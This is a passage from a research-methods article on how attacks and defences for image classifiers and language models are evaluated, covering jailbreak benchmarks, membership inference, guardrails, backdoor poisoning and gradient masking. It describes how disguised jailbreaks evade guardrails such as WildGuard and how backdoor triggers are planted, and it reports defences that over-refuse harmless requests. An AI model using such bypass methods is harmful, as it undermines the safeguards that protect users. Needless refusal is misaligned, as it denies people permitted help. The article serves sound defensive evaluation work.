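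The success rate of an image attack can also depend on which software library implements it. Cinà and colleagues report that one strong attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, on a scale where 100% means that it matched the best result from all attacks combined. Researchers who compare a new attack with a library's version of an existing one should therefore first check that the library version reaches the existing attack's published performance.

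Beyer and colleagues also point out that attacks on language models are expensive and that 50 requests can be enough to establish a large effect. These are good reasons to use small collections in exploratory work. They apply less well to a paper that claims a five-point improvement, and a large sample would not remove the 14-point spread between implementations.

### Pairing attacked and unattacked rates

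*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from an industry consortium, includes the baseline in its main score. It tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, first unmodified and then disguised by known jailbreaks. The results cover eleven attacks; a twelfth was dropped because the judge could not handle it. Both rates are percentages of individual responses, so the attacks gained no advantage from extra attempts. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and the difference of 7.57 points is the "resilience gap".

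Two of the categories show why it is useful to pair the unsafe rate under attack with the rate without an attack. Under attack, the rates were almost the same, at 16.67% for violent crimes and 17.67% for sexual content. Without an attack, they were 1.56% and 20.31%. The jailbreaks therefore accounted for nearly all of the unsafe rate for violent crimes and apparently none of it for sexual content. The baseline for violent crimes is rough, though, because it is based on three unsafe responses out of 192.

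Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the disguised requests, or answered in a form that the judge could not read. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, and only the first would indicate robustness.

The judge is the weak point of the benchmark. On 859 responses with human labels, mostly from a single reviewer, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results, because they cannot hold for the benchmark itself. By the formula above, a judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and the reported rates are far lower. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of the benchmark's safe responses, perhaps because more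 of them were plain refusals. Some of the 7.57 points may be due to the judge, if disguised requests produce responses that it is more likely to flag wrongly.

The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark and 7.57 in the later one. MLCommons warns against reading this drop as progress in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

### Baselines for privacy attacks

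A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a model's training data included a particular text or image, which can matter for privacy and copyright. A tester who knows the training data can score the attack without a judge, but she needs non-members, items the model never saw, to compare with the members. Researchers usually report an attack's success as the share of members it detects when, say, 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged.

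Companies often keep their training data secret, so researchers have collected examples that were in the data (members) and examples that were not (non-members) after the model was trained. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such collections with "blind" methods that never query the model. If the two groups were alike, a blind method could do no better than guessing. A blind method beat the best published attack on all eight, including these five examples.

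| Collection | False accusations allowed | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier ones against one month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Members and non-members most often differ because they date from different periods. The members in WikiMIA are articles about events before 2017, and the non-members are about events from 2023 onwards. Checking whether the latest date in a text falls before 2023 detected 52.3% of members, and a classifier that counted words detected 94.7%. Careful matching does not always help. The member and non-member captions in LAION-MI were hard to tell apart on average, but unusual captions still revealed many members.

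The blind method led by less than a point on three of the eight collections, which discredits the test but doesn't show that the blind method is better. Das and colleagues also trained most of their blind methods on labelled members and non-members, which a real attacker might not have. This doesn't weaken their argument, because they were testing the collections. The published attacks may still detect some real traces of training, but results on these collections can't show that they do.

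The remedy is to assign membership at random. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* with OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and recipe. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents that were similar in source, length and difficulty for the model. A coin flip decided which document of each pair went into the training data. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining, with the original data in the original order except where the new documents replaced it.

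The institute's own model, trained with the same seed, had never seen these documents and could serve as a matched reference model. An attacker with a reference model measures how much more probable a text is under the target model than under the reference. This largely removes the effect of some texts being easier to predict than others.

The quality of the reference made a large difference. For 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had seen at most once, the attacks without a reference had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Using an earlier version of the model as the reference raised the AUC to 0.603. A model trained on the same data with a different seed raised it to 0.745, and the exact match raised it to 0.767. A researcher who gave a new attack the different-seed reference and its competitor the earlier version could therefore report an AUC advantage of 0.14 even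 if the new method were no better.

Even the exact match detected only 3.8% of members when 1% of non-members were falsely accused, and a version that allowed for noise in each document detected 8.8%. If 0.2% of the suspected documents were members, more than 99 of every 100 accusations based on the simpler method would be false, which is hard to infer from an AUC of 0.767. Evidence about a whole collection was much stronger, with 13 matched pairs giving an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on it.

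Those pairs do have to match. Training the model on some scientific papers also raised the probability it gave to others that Banaei and colleagues had left out of training. This increase was larger than the effect of including a paper itself. When the team compared 13 papers that the model had never seen with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

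The study covers only the end of one small model's pretraining, and no real attacker would have the exact reference. Most of the analyses, apart from the basic comparison with a reference, were exploratory. Still, the coin flip makes the study's estimate of the average effect more trustworthy than results from collections assembled afterwards.

### A criterion for comparing attacks

In addition to being stable across seeds, a new attack should meet these conditions before it goes to a confirmatory evaluation:

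- The researcher states what the rate counts, including the kind of request, the definition of success, the number of responses per request and whether one success is enough.
- The new attack, its competitor and the unmodified requests get the same requests, model settings and number of responses. The new attack has to beat both of the others. She also reports the computation each attack used and, if that differs a lot, compares them at equal cost.
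- People who don't know which attack produced a response check the judge separately for each attack, until they have labelled at least 100 real failures and, if possible, 100 real successes. The new attack has to stay ahead when she corrects both rates with the plausible error rates least favourable to it.
- For membership inference, chance decides which items are members, and all attacks that use a reference model use the same one. If random assignment is impossible, a blind method has to do no better than guessing. The attacks are compared at a low rate of false accusations.

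Labelled responses can come from the exploratory runs, provided the attack and the judge have not changed since. If an attack on a request counts as successful when any one of many responses succeeds, the check has to cover the final verdict on each request as well as the verdicts on single responses.

Suppose the measured success rate is 70% for suffix 17 and 55% for the old method, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes for both. If people check 100 failed attacks from each method and find that the judge marked five as successes, the correction least favourable to suffix 17 gives about 75% for suffix 17 and 60% for the old method, so suffix 17 still leads. If they find 40 such errors for suffix 17, its corrected rate could be as low as 50%, and the researcher needs a better judge before she can claim an improvement.

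## What should a defence be compared with?

Researchers should compare a defence with the same system minus the component they are testing. The benefit is the difference in attack success rate or robust accuracy between the two systems. Researchers should use the same comparison to measure the defence's drawbacks, such as lost accuracy or refusals of harmless requests.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a language model on examples of refused jailbreaks and adds a new term to the loss. She tests three versions of the model on 2,000 harmful requests.

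| System | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned on the same examples, without the new term | 21% | 9% |
| Fine-tuned with the new term | 20% | 9% |

The defence lowers the attack success rate by 20 points compared with the original model, but by only 1 point compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The 95% interval for that 1-point difference is about −1.5 to 3.5, and it would be wider if it included variation between training runs. If a gain must be at least 5 points to matter, the estimated gain from the new term is too small. The new term also doesn't explain the extra refusals, because ordinary fine-tuning caused just as many.

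The 20 points are still the right number for a company that is deciding whether to replace the original model. They are only misleading as evidence for the new term. To support a claim about a component, the two systems have to be equal in:

- the base model
- the training data and training time
- the tuning effort, counted as the number of settings tried
- the rule for deciding when training stops
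- the attack, which gets the same budget against both systems and may adapt to each
- the judge, including its error rates on the two systems
- the share of harmless requests refused, which is a result rather than a setting, so the researcher may have to adjust one system until the shares match

### Early stopping and weight decay

The classic examples of unmatched training come from image classifiers. By 2020, researchers had proposed many improvements to plain adversarial training. One of the best known was TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against accuracy on attacked ones.

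Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy under plain adversarial training peaks and then falls. On CIFAR-10, it was 56.8% at its best point but 48.6% at the end of training. The published figure for TRADES, 56.6%, was 8 points higher than the fully trained plain model's because TRADES had been stopped early. When Rice's team trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. With both methods stopped at their best points, and with the network and attack used in the TRADES paper, plain training scored 57.7%, slightly more than TRADES.

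Rice and colleagues picked the best stopping points by test score, but using 1,000 images held out from training to choose the stopping point made the result only 0.2 points worse. They concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent improvements.

That conclusion went slightly too far, because their comparison was not fully matched either. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the two methods used different values of weight decay (a setting that keeps a network's weights small), 0.0005 for Rice's plain models and 0.0002 for TRADES. They trained both methods with both values and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the results for one network.

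| | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

TRADES leads plain training by about 2 points when both use the same weight decay. Its lead grows to 5.1 points if only TRADES uses the better value, but it falls more than a point behind if only plain training does. An unmatched baseline can therefore hide a real gain or create a false one.

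Training settings can change a model's robustness while barely changing its ordinary accuracy. When Pang and colleagues raised the weight decay of plain training from 0.0001 to 0.0005, robust accuracy under a simpler attack rose by 7 points, while accuracy on clean images changed by 0.2 points. Both values were in common use. Across the 21 papers whose settings they listed, training length ranged from 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the training data). They proposed a standard set of training settings, and TRADES retrained with better settings beat the previous best result on the AutoAttack leaderboard.

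### How many refusals does a guardrail cause?

A guardrail is a separate classifier that checks a request before the model receives it. If the guardrail blocks the request, the user gets a fixed refusal message. Otherwise the model responds, and may still refuse because of its own safety training. Papers usually report only the combined result of the guardrail and the model.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counted the guardrail's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. It identified the blocks by an exact match with the guardrail's fixed text, then used a judge to find the model's refusals among the remaining responses. Researchers can do this with stored responses from an earlier experiment, without running the target model again.

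The team placed WildGuard, a guardrail that handles only text, in front of two open models that accept images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each condition had 100 harmful requests. WildGuard's share of all refusals depended on what text it received:

- The attacker showed the request as a picture and typed only "Answer the question shown in the image." WildGuard received that sentence and blocked nothing, so its share was 0%.
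- The attacker disguised the request as a programming task or in formal logic, and WildGuard received the disguised text. It blocked 28 to 30 requests and the model refused another 34 to 44, for a share of 41–45%.
- The model received the disguised request, but the experimenters gave WildGuard the original one. It blocked 98 requests and the model refused about one more, for a share of 99%.

The last condition cannot occur in deployment, because an attacker would not supply the undisguised request. It can occur by accident in an evaluation, because test collections may store the original and disguised versions side by side, and the reference code for one defence has a single field for both. The team audited several other code releases and found a similar risk, but did not show that it had inflated any published result.

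The team also ran the same attacks without WildGuard, because the share of refusals alone does not measure the guardrail's benefit. The table gives attack success rates without and with WildGuard. The attacks in the last two rows use the programming disguise.

| What WildGuard received | Requests blocked | InternVL3-8B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder sentence (request in the picture) | 0 | 8% → 7% | 60% → 59% |
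| Plain request as text | 100 | 5% → 0% | 45% → 0% |
| Disguised request | 28 | 57% → 48% | 60% → 44% |
| Original of the disguised request | 98 | 57% → 1% | 60% → 1% |

WildGuard blocked every plain request to both models. This lowered the attack success rate by 45 points for Pixtral but by only 5 points for InternVL3, which would have refused most of the requests anyway. With the picture attack, InternVL3 refused 91 requests on its own, so the guarded system looked safe although the guardrail did nothing.

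Another defence, ECSO, lost its apparent benefit when it was tested with the text the attacker had sent. ECSO asks the model to check its own answer and, if the answer seems harmful, to write a new one from a caption of the image. When the experimenters supplied the original request, ECSO cut attack success by 8 to 38 percentage points. With the attacker's text, the changes ranged from a 7-point drop to a 4-point rise, and none was significant.

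Most of the difference came from the step that writes the new answer, although the team had predicted that it would come from the checking step. The writing step received the plain request, so the model no longer faced the attack. SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases the request and takes a majority vote, did not have this problem. It cut the success rate of the programming disguise on InternVL3 from 57% to 2 or 3% under both procedures.

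The team came up with the split between guardrail and model after collecting the first data, but they then registered predictions and confirmed them on 20 new conditions. The exact percentages are specific to these models and attacks.

### Refusing more of everything

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% and no use. A less obvious version of this defence refuses a random share *r* of all requests. It cannot recognise an attack, but it still reduces the attack success rate to

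$$(1-r)\times\text{original rate}$$

This gives a simple standard for judging real defences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested eleven defences on six models. One of them, Self-Defend, makes the model examine a request before answering. On Mistral-7B, it cut the share of unsafe requests accepted from 28% to 1%. But on a test set of harmless questions containing alarming words, it raised the share refused outright from 0.4% to 80.8%.

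A random refuser that turned away as many of the harmless questions would accept

$$28\%\times\frac{100-80.8}{100-0.4}\approx 5.4\%$$

of the unsafe requests. Random refusal would therefore have achieved about 23 of the 27 points, and only about 4 reflect an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same defence cut unsafe acceptance from 7.5% to 1.5%, while harmless refusals rose from 4.8% to 17.2%. A random refuser would have accepted 6.5% there, so most of that smaller gain is genuine.

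A filter that rejects improbable text did worse than random refusal on Mistral. It raised refusals of ordinary requests from 2% to 43.3% and still let through 27.5% of unsafe requests, compared with about 16% for random refusal. However, the filter is designed to catch strange strings of characters, and these unsafe requests contained none.

Random refusal is a weak baseline. A better control is the undefended model with an instruction to be more cautious, adjusted until the model refuses as many harmless requests as the defended one. Comparisons between defences should also account for helpfulness. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), an established method that trains a model to prefer some responses over others often reduced jailbreaks at least as much as one of the paper's new methods, but it also reduced helpfulness more.

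How often a defence blocks harmless requests also depends on which requests are tested. WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but 78 of 100 that researchers had selected because they look suspicious. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes prompt-injection defences that handle a harmless task normally when it comes first in a prompt, but often refuse it when it comes second. A test with one task per prompt would not detect this.

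The refusal rate of a defended model should be compared with that of the undefended model on the same inputs. In experiments by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 79% of harmless requests when an unrelated image was attached, and 93% when a defence called SAGE was also used, so SAGE added 14 percentage points. Without the image or SAGE, the model refused 20%. Using that figure as the baseline would attribute 73 points to SAGE, although most of the increase came from the image.

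### Measuring cost on an unpoisoned twin

The same mistake affects defences against backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. A defence is meant to remove the backdoor. Researchers attribute the resulting loss of accuracy on clean images to the removal, but the same treatment might also lower the accuracy of a model that has no backdoor.

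Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that they reported too little about behaviour under benign conditions. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, credit that review with recommending a control without an attack, and turn the idea into a procedure:

1. Train a poisoned model.
2. Train a twin with the same recipe, schedule and seed, but without the poison.
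3. Apply the identical defence to both.
4. Report the twin's loss of accuracy, called the tare, beside the poisoned model's loss. (The tare of a scale is the weight of the empty container.)

Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments on BackdoorBench, a public benchmark whose software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. Most twins therefore contained up to ten poisoned images, and they rejected any twin on which the trigger worked 5% of the time or more. Later runs with no poisoned images changed the tare by at most 0.35 points. The table shows losses for five of the eight defences against BadNets, a simple backdoor attack, averaged over eleven seeds.

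| Defence | Points lost by the poisoned model | Points lost by the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |

Fine-pruning seemed to improve the poisoned model slightly, but it lowered the twin's accuracy by a point. SAU and I-BAU harmed the twin more than the poisoned model, so removing a backdoor cannot fully explain their reported losses. The ANP row is also flawed because the benchmark chose ANP's main setting using attack success on the test set. When the setting was chosen without using attack success, ANP's tare rose to 6.44.

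For three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks, several defences appeared to raise accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced this to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and is normally lowered towards the end of training. BackdoorBench had copied its schedule from much longer runs. The first reduction was due at epoch 100, but training lasted only 100 epochs, so the rate never dropped. This left the models undertrained, and fine-tuning improved them whether or not they had a backdoor.

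To test this explanation, the team changed only the schedule. On twins for WaNet, one of the three attacks, three defences gained an average of 1.84 points with the original schedule, which never took effect, and lost 0.78 with a working one. On BadNets twins, they gained 2.08 points with the schedule that never took effect and lost 0.50 with the working one. Across all seeds and defences, 131 of 132 results had the sign expected from the schedule.

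Of the 48 papers on defences that the team read in full, two relied on these undertrained models to claim that a defence did not reduce accuracy. One of them, on a defence called CGD, reported an accuracy gain of 3.4 points on WaNet. In the team's rerun, CGD also raised the twin's accuracy by 2.4 points, but with a working training schedule it lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.4 points.

The tare did not change how the defences rank against any single attack, because they all start from the same poisoned model. Subtracting it is also not enough to find the loss caused by removing the backdoor. Averaged over seven defences, the poisoned models lost 2.34 points and the twins lost 1.98, a difference of 0.36. But the twins also started 2.06 points higher, so they were 2.42 points ahead after treatment. The experiment cannot show how much of that lead is due to removing the backdoor, so the team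 reports both figures.

The team counted a backdoor as installed if the trigger worked at least 90% of the time before any defence. They discarded any condition in which installation failed in three or more of five seeds, since a defence cannot remove a backdoor that isn't there. When they reduced the poisoned share of the data from 10% to 1%, they discarded three of four conditions under this rule. Four of their predictions covered both 5% and 1% poisoning, and they recorded all four as failed, although the predictions had held at 5%.

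The rule is safe because it uses only results from before the defence was applied. Discarding runs after seeing how well the defence performed could favour the runs where it did well. Jailbreak tests need a similar rule, because a defence can prevent at most 5 successful attacks if the undefended model complies with only 5 requests.

### When full matching is too expensive

A research group may not be able to afford to train a large model twice. Identical settings also aren't always fair, because a new method may need a different weight decay from the old one. In that case, both methods should get the same number of trials, and each should use the setting that performs best on validation data.

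The objection is weak for guardrails and other components that a researcher can switch off, because the matched baseline needs no training. It is stronger for defences that change the model itself, but partial controls can still rule out some explanations.

When the twin is missing, one option is to replace it with a separately trained clean model of the same design. This also helps when nobody knows which examples contain poison. Xu and colleagues tried this with eight defences. For four of them, including fine-tuning, the average error was between 0.12 and 0.68 points, which is small enough to detect a false gain of 2 points but not a drop of 0.13 points. For the other four, the error was between 1.58 and 6.79 points, so one replacement model is not enough.

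A stand-in from another model family is much riskier. The same fine-tuning lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 26.0 points for a clean Mistral-7B but only 7.7 points for a clean Qwen2.5-7B.

A placebo can test whether the specific idea behind a defence matters. *NeuroArmor* (2026) presents a defence that adjusts a model's internal representations using safe versions of the same prompt. The placebo was a simpler control that pushed the representations in a general "safe" direction. It helped, but much less than the full defence, which is evidence that a general push towards safety doesn't explain the defence's full effect.

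A researcher can also give the baseline more training time and tuning than the new method. If the new method still wins, the unequal treatment cannot explain the gain. If she lacks the resources for any of these comparisons, she can report that one finished model is more robust than another, without attributing the difference to a particular component.

### A criterion for defences

Before a defence goes to a confirmatory evaluation, it should meet these conditions:

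- The baseline is the same system without the new component, with equal training data, training time, tuning effort, stopping rule, attack budget and judge. The gain over this baseline has to be stable across seeds.
- The attack works without the defence. Before running the defence, the researcher sets a minimum success rate above the smallest gain that matters, and discards any condition in which most runs fall short.
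- The defence receives only the information it would have in deployment.
- The defended system refuses no more harmless requests than the baseline. If it refuses more, the researcher makes the baseline equally cautious and compares them again. The harmless requests include ordinary ones and ones that look suspicious.
- The researcher also applies the defence to a system that nobody has attacked, and reports that loss beside the loss on the attacked system.

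Self-Defend would not yet pass on either Mistral or Llama, because it refused many more harmless requests than the undefended models. The Llama result is the more promising one to compare next with an undefended model that also refuses about 17% of the harmless questions.

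## How can a researcher tell whether a defence was attacked hard enough?

A researcher can test the attack by checking that its results follow a few logical rules and that it finds weaknesses she has planted. These tests often show that an attack was too weak, but they can't prove that it was strong enough.

When an attack finds no harmful change to an image, either no such change exists within the allowed limit or the search missed it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare the evaluation of a defence to a mathematical proof, since both have to show that something is impossible. Readers reject a proof once they find a mistake in it, without having to show that the theorem is false. Zimmermann and colleagues likewise want a flaw in the evaluation to be enough to withdraw confidence in a defence, even if nobody has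 broken it.

A failed attack is better evidence that a defence works when the attack is stronger. Suppose one in ten new defences works, and an attack exposes 30% of those that don't. Only about 14% of the defences that survive this attack work. If the attack exposes 95% of the ineffective defences, about 69% of the survivors work.

### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to the attack without removing the classifier's weakness. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow. Slightly larger changes may still fool the classifier, and an attack that doesn't use the gradient can find them.

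Designers often mask gradients by accident. They can do so by using a layer without a useful gradient, adding randomness to the network, or training against a single weak attack. A mistake in the evaluation code can also mask gradients, as the Sabre case showed.

### Rules that every attack should obey

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues lists several checks for weak attacks. Most follow from simple logic, so a failed check points to a problem with the attack or the code, whatever the defence.

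Raising ε, the limit on the size of an attack's changes, should not lower the attack's success rate, because every change allowed under the lower limit is also allowed under the higher one. If an attack fools the model on 40% of images at one limit and 35% at twice that limit, it has missed successful changes for at least 5% of the images at the higher limit.

An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. Accuracy should fall sharply well before that point. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

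An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step. If doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate, the original search had not finished. On CIFAR-10, gradient attacks generally finish within 100 or 1,000 steps, but attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues add that few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low limit is hard to justify by the threat model.

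An attack with less access to the network should not beat one with more access, because an attacker who knows the whole network can do everything that an attacker who sees only its outputs can do. If random noise, or an image made to fool a different model, succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack missed an adversarial example, and gradient masking is a likely reason.

A gradient attack has to be compared with a query-only attack image by image. Suppose the gradient attack fools 50 of 100 images and the query-only attack fools 40. The gradient attack fools more images, as expected, but if it failed on 15 of those 40, at least 65 images are vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as robust only if it withstands every attack.

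A researcher can also test the attack by disabling parts of the defence. If the defence relies on randomness, the attack should succeed once she fixes the random choices. If the network still looks robust after she removes the protective components, something else is obstructing the attack.

An attack can pass all these checks and still be weak, for example if it misses the same third of vulnerable images at every ε. Researchers also often skip the checks. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) point out in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the thirteen defences Tramèr's team broke in 2020 came out after the guide.

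### Planting a weakness

Zimmermann and colleagues take a more direct approach. They alter the defended network so that every test image certainly has an adversarial version, then see whether the original attack finds one. For each image, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. She makes two groups of altered copies. The inner copies differ from the image by clearly less than ε, and the boundary copies by exactly ε.
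2. She runs both groups through the defended network up to its last layer and records the internal features.
3. She replaces the last layer with a new one, trained to tell the two groups apart. The network now answers "inner" or "boundary" instead of naming an object.
4. She confirms that it separates the groups perfectly, and skips the image if it doesn't. The original image counts as inner, so every boundary copy is now an allowed change that flips the answer.
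5. She runs the original attack on the altered network and records whether it flips the answer.
6. She tries about as many random changes as the attack made queries. If these succeed nearly as often, the test was too easy.

The rest of the network stays the same, so whatever obstructed the attack before should still obstruct it. A perfect attack would succeed on every image, but Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

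The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven. For one of the other two, the attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of images, because part of the network kept adjusting itself during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 raised this rate to 100%. The corrected attack cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

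The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, and the original attack had ignored it. An attack that took the detector into account cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. For such defences, Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted test, in which the attack has to find a change that sets off the detector. Otherwise, an attack that ignores the detector could pass because the detector rarely reacts in the altered network.

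Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack pushed the classifier away from its own answer instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test missed this flaw because the altered network starts with no mistakes. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to show anything.

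An evaluation that fails the test is poor evidence, but the defence may still be robust. A successful attack remains valid even if it fails the test. For each of the thirteen defences, a stronger attack had greatly reduced its robustness, and four of these attacks failed the test. Those four were good enough to refute the published claims, but even stronger attacks probably exist.

The test caught eleven of the thirteen original evaluations, all of which were flawed. This gives an estimate of how often it catches a bad evaluation (the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 98%), but not of how often it would reject a good one. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random changes. Because the researcher can adjust the difficulty, she has some room to tune the test until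 the attack passes. For a confirmatory evaluation, she should decide in advance how difficult the test will be and how far the attack must outperform random changes.

### Warning signs during the search

Pintor and colleagues wrote software that monitors a gradient attack while it runs. It looks for six problems:

| Indicator | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error |
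| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more among almost identical images |
| Silent success | The attack found a harmful change but returned a harmless one |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in for the defended system, but not the system itself |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change |

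The researcher checks the first two on a few images before the main attack, because either would make a full run useless. She checks the next three afterwards. If the attack still fails without explanation, she tries it with no limit.

Silent success is an ordinary programming mistake in which the attack returns the last image it tried instead of the best one. Pintor and colleagues found it in the standard attack of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks.

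Every original evaluation of the seven defences triggered at least one indicator, while two sound evaluations triggered none. Corrected attacks reduced the seven defences' robust accuracy to between 0% and 9%. The corrected attack on k-Winners Take All, which left the 9%, still triggered two indicators. Tramèr's team had brought that defence close to 0%, so the corrected attack was probably still too weak.

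The software also gave warnings for six models from leading conferences, most of them listed on a public leaderboard. Even with no limit on how much an image could be changed, attacks failed on between two and ten of the ten images tried. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. This is a good reason to attack the models again, but the study reports no stronger attack on them, so it doesn't establish whether their robustness is overstated. A defence that triggers none of the six indicators may still not be robust.

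### What standard attack suites add

A standard suite of attacks prevents designers from choosing, even unintentionally, the settings that their defence withstands best. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need little or no manual tuning. Two follow the gradients of different loss functions, one looks for the smallest input change that causes an error, and one uses only the model's outputs. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that when AutoAttack's creators re-evaluated more than 50 models, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

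Some of the checks above are now automatic. AutoAttack displays a warning if it encounters randomness or zero gradients. RobustBench, a leaderboard based on AutoAttack, flags a model if the output-only attack beats the others.

Pintor and colleagues tested AutoAttack's two gradient attacks separately on the seven defences. The table shows the robust accuracy of five of these defences under each attack, measured on 100 images per defence.

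| Defence | Original attack | First AutoAttack attack | Second AutoAttack attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners Take All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The first attack did nothing against defensive distillation, and the second did little against Turning a Weakness into a Strength, so running both is much safer than running either alone. But neither came close to matching the corrected attack on k-Winners Take All. The two attacks couldn't run directly on the JPEG defence, and adversarial images made for the undefended network transferred badly to it. A standard suite of attacks is therefore a minimum, and a new kind of defence still needs an attack designed for it.

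### Screening for masking with Auto-ART

A full evaluation takes a lot of computing time, so Talluri's Auto-ART first screens each model for masking. It uses three signals, and two of them have to agree:

- the average size of the gradient is above 0.1
- attacks with and without access to the gradient differ in success by more than 0.15
- the gradient is very sensitive to noise

The screen detected 11 of 12 "known-masking" configurations, or 92%, with a reported interval from 64% to 100%. This is weak evidence because Talluri does not identify the 12 configurations or explain how they were known to mask gradients, and chose the gradient threshold using the same 12. The abstract also describes the 92% as the share of flagged configurations that really masked gradients, which is a different quantity. Masking often makes the gradient vanish, and the first signal, as defined in the paper, would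 not trigger in that case.

Another score measures how well a network's internal features separate the classes. It ranked ten leaderboard models in a similar order to AutoAttack, with a rank agreement of 0.82 (1 is perfect). Talluri reports that computing the score is about 30 times faster than running AutoAttack. This factor is uncertain because the paper lists the time for a full AutoAttack run as about 360 seconds in one place and 5,420 seconds for a large network in another.

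Of the ten models, the masking screen flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy. Low accuracy isn't evidence of masking, and Talluri cites no independent evidence that these two masked their gradients. All ten models classify CIFAR-10 images, so the thresholds may not suit other data. Auto-ART may help researchers decide which models to examine first, but its score was chosen for its agreement with AutoAttack, so it gives little reason to trust a defence that AutoAttack failed to break.

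### Do the checks work for language models?

The same logic applies to language models, but the checks are less informative. More attempts should still never lower the share of requests on which an attack succeeds at least once, and an attack should still work against the same system with the defence switched off. But text has no obvious equivalent of ε, so a researcher can't check that the attack's success rate reaches 100% as ε grows.

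Attackers with less access to a model routinely beat attackers with more, which breaks the rule about access. Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers who saw only a model's answers could beat automated searches. In an image classifier, this would be a sign of gradient masking, but in a language model it may only confirm that automated search over text is weak.

Success is also measured less exactly, because a judge decides whether each attack worked. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) notes that current model judges wrongly count many failures as successes, and that a stricter threshold reduces these errors. An attack may therefore appear to pass a check only because the judge counted its failures as successes.

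*AgentDyn* (2026) tested adaptive prompt injections against tool-using agents running on three models. The injections succeeded 2.1% of the time on GPT-5-mini, 5.6% on GPT-5.1 and 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, slightly more often than standard templates. The paper concludes that attacks are lagging behind defences and that truly strong attacks have yet to be found, but the low rates could also mean that the models really are resistant.

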